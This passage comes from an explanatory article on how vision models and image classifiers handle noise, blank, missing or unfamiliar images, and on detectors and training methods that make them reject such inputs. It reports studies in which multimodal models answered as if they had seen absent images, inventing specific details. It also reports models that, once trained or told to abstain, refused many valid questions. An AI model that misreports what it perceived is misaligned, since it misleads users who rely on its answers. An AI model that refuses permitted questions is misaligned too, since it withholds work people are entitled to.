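Tong and colleagues used the same noise image throughout, so despite the large number of questions, their results provide little evidence about how answers vary with the noise. They tested proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash only on the original photographs. The test also doesn't measure how often a model would recognise static if asked what the image showed. Results on noisy photographs don't measure this either, because those photographs still contain an object to name.

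### Missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions as if they had seen an image, without expressing any doubt. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage.

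The models sometimes invented very specific details. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Wording made a large difference. The 60% figure comes from questions sent without further instructions, except that the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to some ambiguous ones. When they told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most gave mirage answers 90% to 100% of the time, so an instruction meant to tie answers to the image made the models less likely to report that it was missing. In the companies' own chat applications, the models noticed missing images more often, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment largely removed this advantage.

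GPT-5 judged the replies, and any reply that mentioned neither a missing image nor uncertainty counted as a mirage, so a confident but irrelevant reply would count too. The models date from 2025, and the rate may not hold for those in use in October 2026.

A model can invent a description of an image and still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Random guessing explains part of the accuracy without images, but with five options it would give only about 20%.

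Models can answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images by using the wording of the questions and regularities in the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, and without access to any X-rays, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

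### Blank and unrelated images

A model given an all-black image still receives pixels, unlike a model given no image. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) tested whether a model could tell if a sentence followed from a picture, then replaced the pictures with black ones. Accuracy fell only a little, and the model justified its answers by describing basketball players or a person washing dishes.

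In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 1,000 questions about subjects ranging from X-rays to documents and video frames. They asked each question with the right image, a black image, an unrelated image from the same field and an unrelated image from another field. When given one of the three unsuitable images, the models answered as if it supported the question between 45% and 88% of the time.

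Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave invented answers to 73.9% of the black images, compared with 37.5% of the unrelated images from the same field and 23.7% of those from another field. Across all three inputs, the rate was 45.0% for this model and still 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family.

These rates are probably too high. A language model judged the answers using captions of the images, and when its judgments were compared with 420 human labels, only about 60% of the answers it flagged were actually made up. Human annotators also found some cases difficult. Two of them disagreed on 46 of 140 unrelated images from the same field, but on only 13 of 140 black images.

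Ahmed and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unsuitable inputs. The table gives results from a separate development set of 500 questions. "General refusals" means unanswerable questions about ordinary images.

| Training examples | Invented answers, black image | Invented answers, same field | Invented answers, other field | Refusals with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
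| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right images and general refusals | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right, black and both unrelated kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

When trained only on questions paired with the right images, the model invented an answer for every black image. Adding black images to the training data eliminated these invented answers, but the model still answered questions paired with unrelated photographs. It needed training examples with each kind of unsuitable image, and those examples also made it refuse many valid questions.

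### Why training permits invented answers

Ahmed and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that training may give a model little reason to look at the image. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest average loss a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with the image by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer given what follows the bar. Suppose that the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If both answers are equally common, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the loss. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, it adds only 0.33.

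The other explanation is that the training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a wrong response to them. Inception V3's loss doesn't penalise such responses either. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a vision-language model given a blank or mismatched image answers about the kind of image that usually accompanies the question.

Their experiments fit the second explanation better. From the first explanation, they derived a loss that rewards a model for assigning the answer a higher probability with the right image than with a wrong one. In a diagnostic run, this loss left the rate of invented answers almost unchanged. Adding examples of black images with the correct refusal reduced invented answers to black images to zero.

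### Failure to see and failure to abstain

A model that invents an answer about a missing image has failed to abstain. Poor vision can't be the cause, because there is nothing to see. The same is largely true of black images. Ahmed and colleagues cut invented answers from 72.4% to zero by training only small additions to the language model, leaving the part that processes the image unchanged. The information that the image was black must already have reached the language model, which had not learned to decline when it received that information.

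*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often treat an object mentioned in the question as present when the image doesn't show it. Yet certain units inside the models respond distinctively when an object is absent, and the paper uses these units to detect and correct unsupported answers.

Gemma's loss of accuracy under shot noise is more likely a failure to recognise what the images show, because noise hides details and the right answer was still among the options. Pure noise can involve both failures. A model may mistake the texture for a real surface, or it may detect nothing recognisable and still pick an option. Tong and colleagues' result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

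Their results on ordinary photographs show that a model can be good at recognizing what is in an image but poor at abstaining when no option fits. Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in 79.0% of the cases where a concrete option was right, but in only 32.3% of those where "None of the above" was right. Cambrian, a model with much lower overall accuracy, answered 65.3% of the "None of the above" cases correctly.

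Asking a model to be cautious mostly makes it abstain more often. When Tong and colleagues told the 20 open models to choose "None of the above" if the evidence was insufficient, correct uses of that option rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but incorrect uses rose from 5.2% to 11.2%. The models did not get better at distinguishing questions with sufficient evidence from those without, according to a measure that is independent of how often they chose the option. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, an instruction to abstain cut invented answers from about 45% to 7%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B then refused to answer 38% of the questions that had the right image.

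Training a model on unsuitable images can also make it decline questions about valid ones. The model that Ahmed and colleagues trained this way declined 22.2% of questions about sharp, valid images, and that share rose to 74.8% as they blurred the images. The additional refusals are appropriate when the blur hides the answer.

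## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier that is already trained

A program can reject unsuitable images without changing the classifier, which takes less work than retraining it as Ahmed and colleagues did. The program computes a number from the classifier's outputs or internal features, treats it as a measure of how familiar the image is, and rejects the image if the number is too low. With each of the common scores, the program rejects nearly all static on some ImageNet classifiers but accepts much of it on others. It usually accepts photographs of objects that resemble a known class more often than it accepts static.

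### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score s(x), which should be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and a threshold τ. It accepts image x if s(x) is at least τ. Researchers usually set τ so that the detector accepts 95% of test photographs from the same source as the training images, then report the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, which is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. A perfect detector has a rate of zero, and a detector whose score is unrelated to familiarity has a rate of 95%.

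The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(familiar) > s(unfamiliar)) + ½ × P(s(familiar) = s(unfamiliar)).

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector can have a good AUROC on noise images and still accept nearly all of them. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) gave Gaussian noise to a network trained on CIFAR-100 and used its confidence as the detection score. The AUROC was 0.843, which is "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested, but the detector accepted 99.2% of the noise images.

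A likely reason is that the classifier tends to give noise images nearly identical outputs. Suppose they all have the same score and 84% of the photographs score higher. The AUROC is then 0.84, but any threshold low enough to accept 95% of the photographs also accepts every noise image. A threshold that accepts only 80% of the photographs would reject all the noise images.

Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar images are, either. If 10 of 10,000 images are static and the rest are photographs, a detector that rejects all 10 along with 5% of the photographs makes about 510 rejections, and 98% of them are photographs. Some of those rejections are still useful, because the rejected photographs are more likely than the others to be misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST and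 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It can work even if confidence on noise is high, as long as confidence on familiar images is higher. Their MNIST network was highly confident on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was 0.90 because it was even more confident on most digits. Their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks had the same confidence as each other on this noise, but the AUROC was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100, whose network was less confident on real photographs.

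*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still considered this baseline hard to beat. The baseline's known weakness is that confidence depends on the input's strength as well as its content. In *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling* (2017), Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu multiplied the pixel values of one photograph by 1.3, and VGG-16's confidence rose from 0.925 to 0.969. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes the same weakness as input strength grows without bound.

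Liang and colleagues proposed a detector called ODIN, which changes the softmax and the image. It first applies temperature scaling with a large T. Let S(k) be the resulting probability of class k. A high temperature does more than make all the probabilities smaller, because it also changes how images rank against each other. When T is much larger than the gaps between logits, the top class's score is approximately

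(1/K) × [1 + (top logit − average logit)/T].

The detector therefore ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits, whereas ordinary confidence depends mainly on the few classes whose logits are closest to the top one.

ODIN then adjusts the image and computes the score again:

adjusted x = x + ε × sign(gradient of ln S(top class) with respect to x).

Each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score of the leading class. Attackers use the same kind of step to lower the probability of the correct class. Liang and colleagues observed that the score-raising step tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

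On the CIFAR-100 network, ODIN cut the share of accepted Gaussian noise from 99.2% to 1.0%, and the share of accepted uniform noise from 98.2% to 0.1%. But Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each set of unfamiliar images, using 1,000 examples from that set, so the detector that rejected noise had been tuned on the same kind of noise. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the procedure so that choosing ε requires no unfamiliar images. Even with tuning, the CIFAR-100 network accepted 55.9% of a set of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, compared with 79.2% for plain confidence.

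The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards:

s(x) = ln[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))].

The table shows these scores for three invented images and a classifier with four classes. The ODIN scores use a temperature of 1,000 and omit the image adjustment.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | ODIN score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a panda | 9, 6, 5, 4 | 0.930 | 0.25075 | 9.07 |
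| Dog that could be either of two breeds | 9, 8.5, 2, 1 | 0.622 | 0.25097 | 9.47 |
| Static | 4, 1, 0, −1 | 0.930 | 0.25075 | 4.07 |

Confidence is the same for the static and the panda because the gaps between logits are the same for both images. It also makes the dog look less familiar than the static, because the dog's probability is split between two similar breeds. The energy score ranks both photographs well above the static.

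With many classes, the energy score can make the opposite error. If a classifier assigns a logit of 3 to each of 1,000 classes when shown static, every class has a probability of 0.001, which is the ideal response to an image without an object. But the energy score is 3 + ln(1,000), or 9.9, about the same as for an image with one logit of 9.9 and negligible logits for the rest. A threshold on the energy score may therefore accept the static, while a threshold on confidence would reject it.

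### Scores computed from the features

Other detectors use the features that enter the last layer, of which Inception V3 has 2,048. The Mahalanobis score compares an image's feature vector h with the average feature vector μ(c) of the training images in each class c:

s(x) = −min over c of (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their class averages. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

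Suppose a classifier has two independent features with variances of 4 and 0.04. A photograph that differs from its class average by 2 in the first and 0.2 in the second has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 + 0.04/0.04 = 2. Static that differs by 1 in both has a squared distance of 1/4 + 1/0.04 = 25.25. The static is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because training images almost never produce its value for the second feature.

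The nearest-neighbour score scales all feature vectors to length 1 and takes the negative of the distance from the new image to its Kth nearest training image, so closer images score higher. It doesn't assume that the features of each class form a single cluster. Bitterwolf and colleagues used K = 1,000. Because ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, an image usually needs to be close to most of a class to get a high score. The method must also store the training features, which for Inception V3 would be about 2.6 billion numbers.

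If static produces features in unusual directions, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances should both detect it, even if one logit is large. If it produces short feature vectors, the Mahalanobis score can miss it, as the norm-halving test in *Mahalanobis++* showed. The nearest-neighbour score does not depend on vector length, but it fails if the features of static point in the same direction as those of some photographs.

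Subramanya and colleagues modelled each class as a Gaussian distribution over VGG-16's logits and used Bayes' rule to turn the densities into class probabilities. As they added stronger Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs, confidence measured this way fell steadily, while softmax confidence did not. With blur, the two measures behaved similarly. The researchers didn't compare the lower confidence with the network's accuracy at each noise level, so it is unclear whether the new values were better calibrated.

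Their method is less promising for pure noise, because Bayes' rule compares the classes only with each other and can give high confidence to a point far from all of them. They reasoned that confidence should be low for such a point because it is about equally distant from every class. But if two equally common classes are centred at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, a point at 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer class, yet that class gets a probability of 0.9999. The Mahalanobis score avoids this problem because it uses the distance itself, without dividing by a total over the classes.

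### Seventeen simple tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on simple artificial images that any good detector should reject. They wrote 17 recipes and made 400 images from each, with the file formats and sizes of real ImageNet photographs. Four recipes produce pixel noise: uniform noise, Gaussian noise around mid-grey, noise that randomly sets every colour value to zero or full brightness, and photographs with shuffled pixels. Others produce blurred noise, stripes, blobs or a single colour. Each recipe is a separate test, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs.

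They recommend counting failures instead of averaging the results. An average could hide that a detector accepts every black image, which is a serious fault because a covered or broken camera can produce such images.

The table gives each detector's acceptance rate on images whose values are randomly either zero or full brightness. ViT-B and DeiT3-B are vision transformers of the same size, trained with different recipes. ConvNeXt and BiT are convolutional networks. Some of the networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection of about 21,800 classes from which the usual 1,000 come.

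| Network | Earlier training | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 85.2% |
| DeiT3-B | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-21k | 1.2% | 60.2% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 51.7% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

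Every score fails this test on at least one network. Plain confidence does best in these examples, which fits the earlier finding that many networks with 1,000 classes are not very confident on static. But BiT was confident enough on about half of the noise images for them to pass as photographs, and it did nearly as badly on Gaussian noise, at 48.2%. The energy score did badly on ConvNeXt-T, even though the network's confidence on this noise was almost always low. Most of the images that passed the energy threshold must therefore have had fairly high logits for many classes at once.

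ViT-B and DeiT3-B without earlier training have the same number of parameters, and both reject all of this noise by confidence. With the Mahalanobis score, one accepts 0.5% of it and the other 99.8%. The training recipe evidently affects where the features of this noise lie, and neither the architecture nor the network's confidence shows where that is.

Plain images caused even more trouble. With the Mahalanobis score, the pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepted every black, white and grey image, though using its confidence instead would have rejected them all. The same happened with ViM, another feature-based score. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training features vary, and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant called relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.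 A plausible cause is that simple synthetic images often produce feature vectors with small norms.

Confidence also failed on some images, and a ConvNeXt-B trained only on the usual 1,000 classes accepted 60.5% of those showing horizontal coloured stripes. A score based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages did better overall than the other feature-based scores, but failed several tests on seven networks. The pretrained ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score passed all 17 tests.

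This study did not test Inception V3. The network's low confidence on noise in the blog post described earlier suggests that a confidence threshold would reject ordinary static, but it is little evidence of how the network's features would behave. The 17 recipes are public, so a user could easily test Inception V3 on them.

### Why a model of image likelihood doesn't solve the problem

One could instead train a second network to estimate how probable an image is, without choosing a label, and reject images with a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with normalising flows, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs, three kinds of generative model that learn a probability density over images. After training on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, the models gave higher likelihoods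 to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood would therefore tend to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. A small calculation shows how a simple image can have a high likelihood without resembling anything in the training set. Suppose that the training images are themselves Gaussian static with 3,072 colour values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Measure each value from mid-grey, in units of the noise's standard deviation. A perfect model then gives image x the log-likelihood

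ln p(x) = constant − ½ × (sum of the squared values of x).

For typical static, the sum is about 3,072. For a flat grey image it is zero, so the flat image's log-likelihood is about 1,536 higher. The flat image is the most likely one, but the model would almost never generate it, because there are vastly more ways to produce static.

In high dimensions, typical samples need not lie where the density is highest. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed checking whether new images have a likelihood typical of familiar ones. This test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low, so it would reject the flat grey image. It detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where a plain likelihood threshold had failed, but it can still miss unfamiliar images whose likelihood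 is typical.

A likelihood model trained on photographs can easily detect static. If each colour value is equally likely to be any of 256 levels, no model can encode the noise in fewer than 8 bits per value on average. Photographs need far fewer, because neighbouring pixels help to predict one another. A good model of photographs therefore gives such noise a low likelihood, but it is likely to give a blank frame a high one, because the frame's pixels are perfectly predictable. If such a model screened the inputs to Inception V3, it might reject static but accept a black image from a camera with its lens cap on.

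### Photographs of unfamiliar objects

Most research on these detectors uses photographs of objects outside the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found that many did contain an object from an ImageNet class.

| Test set | Share with an object from the 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
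| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap came from the categories themselves. Places includes hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other pictures had a familiar object in the background. One photograph showed a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error in the test. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, which counted as a success.

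This contamination makes all detectors look worse, especially good ones. A detector that accepts 95% of images with a familiar object and rejects all others would still accept about 57% of the images in Places. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that did contain a familiar object.

To avoid this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They personally checked each of its 5,879 photographs, which cover 64 classes. The next table gives the share of photographs accepted as familiar, averaged over the 64 classes. The last column uses the angle between an image's features and the average features of each class, followed by a softmax.

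| Network | Earlier training | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 62.7% | 45.0% |
| ViT-B | none | 69.5% | 68.1% | 60.0% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 47.2% | 43.3% | 49.6% | 51.8% | 42.6% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 67.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 77.9% | 62.1% |

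ResNet-50, the closest of these networks to Inception V3 in age and design, accepted most of the unfamiliar photographs even with the score that worked best for it. The Mahalanobis score was the best for the pretrained ViT-B and the worst for ResNet-50, so the best score depends on the network here as well. Relative Mahalanobis did better than confidence for most networks, despite its many failures on the simple tests. A detector chosen for its results on photographs can therefore still accept black frames.

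Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped ViT-B considerably. Some NINCO classes also occur in ImageNet-21k and so were not entirely new to the network, which could have given it an unfair advantage. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between classes with and without this overlap.

The averages hide large differences between classes. The pretrained ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score accepted none of the pictures of a Mexican cactus, but it accepted 98% of the pictures of the Galápagos fur seal, which classifiers often label "sea lion". It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which networks confuse with bagels. People would struggle to tell the seal from a sea lion, but not a doughnut from a bagel. A similar network trained to distinguish the classes of ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the seal pictures "fur seal", so the photographs contain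 enough information to identify the animal.

A fur seal labelled "sea lion" is a different kind of mistake from static labelled "jellyfish". The seal shares most of its visible features with sea lions, and the wrong label still gives the user some information about the picture. To reject the seal, a detector must draw a finer boundary than the classifier had to learn. Static looks nothing like a jellyfish to a person. A detector accepts it because of how the network happens to respond to meaningless texture, and computing a different score from the same network often solves the problem.

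### Detectors built on image-text models

OpenAI trained the model CLIP on captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and a text that belong together. A method called maximum concept matching can use CLIP as a detector without any training on ImageNet's labels. It encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a teapot" for each of the 1,000 classes, measures the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value as the score.

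The resulting scores are far lower than ordinary confidence values. If the best sentence has a similarity of 0.30 and all the others have 0.20, the score is only 0.0011, barely above the 0.001 of a uniform guess. The low scores don't hurt detection, because the threshold depends only on how images rank against each other.

In the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, maximum concept matching failed none of the 17 simple tests with a larger CLIP model and one with a smaller model. Without the softmax, the raw similarity failed 14 tests with the larger model and 15 with the smaller one, probably because artificial images can have a fairly high similarity to all the sentences at once. The softmax cancels whatever the similarities have in common, so only an image that matches one class better than the rest gets a high score. The energy score failed on ConvNeXt-T, probably for a related reason.

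On NINCO, however, the larger CLIP model accepted 67.1% of the photographs and the smaller one 79.8%, no better than many ordinary classifiers. The method has no sentence for "doughnut", and a photograph of a doughnut matches "bagel" much better than it matches most other classes. The list of 1,000 names still limits the detector, even though the model has learned from captions about many other things. Networks that started from CLIP and were then trained on ImageNet labels did better, and the best of them accepted 39.1%, but none did as well as the pretrained ViT-B.

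### Newer benchmarks

These percentages date from 2023 and don't describe the best detectors of 2026. Later work has partly adopted cleaner test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO alongside ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. It also presents ImageNet-O as a collection of concepts absent from the 1,000 classes, although Bitterwolf and colleagues had found objects from those classes in a fifth of the images they checked. Results on ImageNet-O still need to be corrected before they are of much use for judging a detector. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a much larger dataset for this research, with 3.1 million images.

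Removing familiar objects still leaves other shortcuts. If familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections, they may differ in compression, resolution or framing. A detector can then score well by responding to those differences, even if it can't recognise a new object. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated gain in detection to which dataset the images came from.

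*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) instead takes its test images from ImageNet's validation set. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of those photographs, about 1,900 images, have no valid class. A detector can't rely on differences between collections to flag such images. The objection doesn't apply to static, because its texture is what makes it unfamiliar, and a detector that responds to that texture is working correctly.

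## Classifiers trained to be unsure on noise, or allowed to give no label

A detector can only use the logits and features the classifier already produces, but training can change these without noticeably affecting the test score. Hein and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 that each misclassified 8.87% of the test photographs. One had a mean confidence of 0.825 on noise images and the other 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. The second network was also trained on noise images, with a loss that penalised confident predictions on them.

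### Penalising confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues call this method confidence-enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = average over photographs of [−ln p(correct class)] + λ × average over noise images of [ln p(top class)].

With ten classes, the second average has a minimum of ln(0.1), or −2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.1. At a confidence of 0.825, it is −0.19. The noise images were the blurred ones described earlier. With λ = 1, they made up half of every training batch.

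CEDA lowers confidence on the noise images it samples, but images close to them can still get confident answers. A stricter version, adversarial confidence enhanced training or ACET, looks for those images during training. Around each noise image z, it searches all images u whose pixel values differ from those of z by at most ε, and penalises the most confident answer it finds:

λ × average over noise images z of [max over u within ε of z of ln p(top class for u)].

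Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white, and searched for 40 steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ACET takes far more computation than CEDA. They tested all the networks with the 200-step search described earlier. The table gives mean confidences for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
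|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| *Test error* | *8.87%* | *8.87%* | *8.44%* |

The search undid almost all of CEDA's effect but very little of ACET's. Neither method helped with photographs of unfamiliar objects and scenes, which look much more like the training photographs than noise does. Both made the network less confident on pictures of house numbers, perhaps because these, like blurred noise, have large smooth areas.

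The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so the value of 0.100 shows only that the networks had learned to recognise that kind of noise. The scaling test described earlier is more informative because it starts from uniform noise without any blur. After ordinary training, 99.9% of the scaled and clipped CIFAR-10 images got a confidence above 95%, and ACET reduced this to 3.4%. But on house numbers, half of these images still got confident answers. The typical scaling factor there was 49.8, which turns 98% of the values white, and the training noise contained few such images.

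ACET can also improve a network's answers to valid images without slowing the growth in confidence that the theorem about ReLU networks predicts beyond the valid range. On CIFAR-100, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 9.9 with and without ACET. When the scaled images were clipped to the valid range, the ordinary network still gave confident answers for 99.8% of them, while the ACET network gave no confident answers.

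Accuracy changed little on the other datasets. The largest increase in test error was on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74% with CEDA. Hein and colleagues didn't try either method on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Inception V3 may benefit less on ordinary static, because its confidence in the blog post's test was already very low. But a search of images close to the static could still find some that it labels with high confidence.

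Grezes changed the units of the network instead of adding noise images to the training data. Each unit's usual output is multiplied by

exp(−(distance from the unit's centre)² / σ²),

so the output fades to zero for inputs far from the centre. If σ is large enough, the factor is close to 1 for all the training data, which makes it possible to convert an existing network without changing its answers. After conversion and retraining, the MNIST network was less confident on random images than an ordinary one and still classified digits accurately.

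### Real photographs as outliers

Outlier exposure uses real images where CEDA uses noise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained classifiers and trained them a little further, with a penalty on every outlier image of

−(1/K) × [ln p(1) + … + ln p(K)].

Like CEDA's penalty, this penalty is lowest when all K classes have equal probability, but it depends on every probability instead of only the largest. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For networks trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution) and Places365 (365 types of scene), the outliers came from the larger ImageNet collection, with the usual 1,000 classes removed.

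Each cell in the table shows the false alarm rate before and after outlier exposure. This rate is the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the outliers. The detector uses only the classifier's confidence as its score.

| Training data | Gaussian noise | Similar photographs | Average over all test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% → 0.7% | 43.5% → 28.0% (CIFAR-100) | 34.9% → 9.5% |
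| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% → 12.1% | 64.9% → 62.1% (CIFAR-10) | 62.7% → 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.6% → 45.4% | 67.3% → 11.6% (other ImageNet classes) | 66.3% → 14.0% |
| Places365 | 37.1% → 9.4% | 87.3% → 87.5% (other types of scene) | 63.5% → 28.2% |

Training on real outliers therefore improved the detection of noise, even though the outliers were pictures of things. It only sometimes helped networks reject photographs similar to their training images. The CIFAR-10 network got better at rejecting CIFAR-100 photographs, which CEDA and ACET had not achieved. But both CIFAR sets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the outliers probably showed many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-100, even without the CIFAR images. The Places365 network didn't improve on new types of scene.

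The Tiny ImageNet network is an exception to the pattern that networks with more classes are less confident on noise. Before outlier exposure, its AUROC on Gaussian noise was 0.337, so a random noise image got higher confidence than a random familiar photograph about two times in three. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.765, and using the penalty itself as the detection score raised it to 0.971. The penalty can distinguish two outputs with the same top probability if one spreads the rest evenly over the other classes and the other leaves most of them near zero.

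The choice of outliers matters. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by adding noise to the training photographs, but the network quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. If the classifier will be used on noisy photographs, penalising confident answers on these outliers also works against the noise training that helped Inception V3.

Variety also mattered more than quantity. Outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes worked better than outliers from ten, but adding classes beyond about 50 brought almost no further gain. Reducing the web collection to 50,000 images made hardly any difference. Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network improved its performance on the hardest test images but made it slightly worse at detecting noise.

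Test accuracy was again a poor guide to the rate of false alarms. Further training with outliers cut the CIFAR-10 network's average false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5%, but raised its test error only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start did better on both measures, with an error of 4.26% and a false alarm rate of 6.15%.

### An extra class for everything else

A more obvious solution is to add a class called "noise" or "none of these" and train the network to assign outliers to it. For ImageNet, the softmax then has 1,001 outputs, and static has a correct label. The usual objection, given in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), is that someone must collect the outliers and that they are too varied to model well.

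Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal network would learn from each method. Let r be the probability that an image is familiar rather than an outlier, and m the highest class probability assuming that it is familiar. With an extra class, one minus the probability of that class equals r. With outlier exposure, the ideal confidence is

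r × m + (1 − r)/K.

The next table applies these formulas to three invented images and a classifier with ten classes.

| Image | r | m | Score with an extra class | Confidence with outlier exposure |
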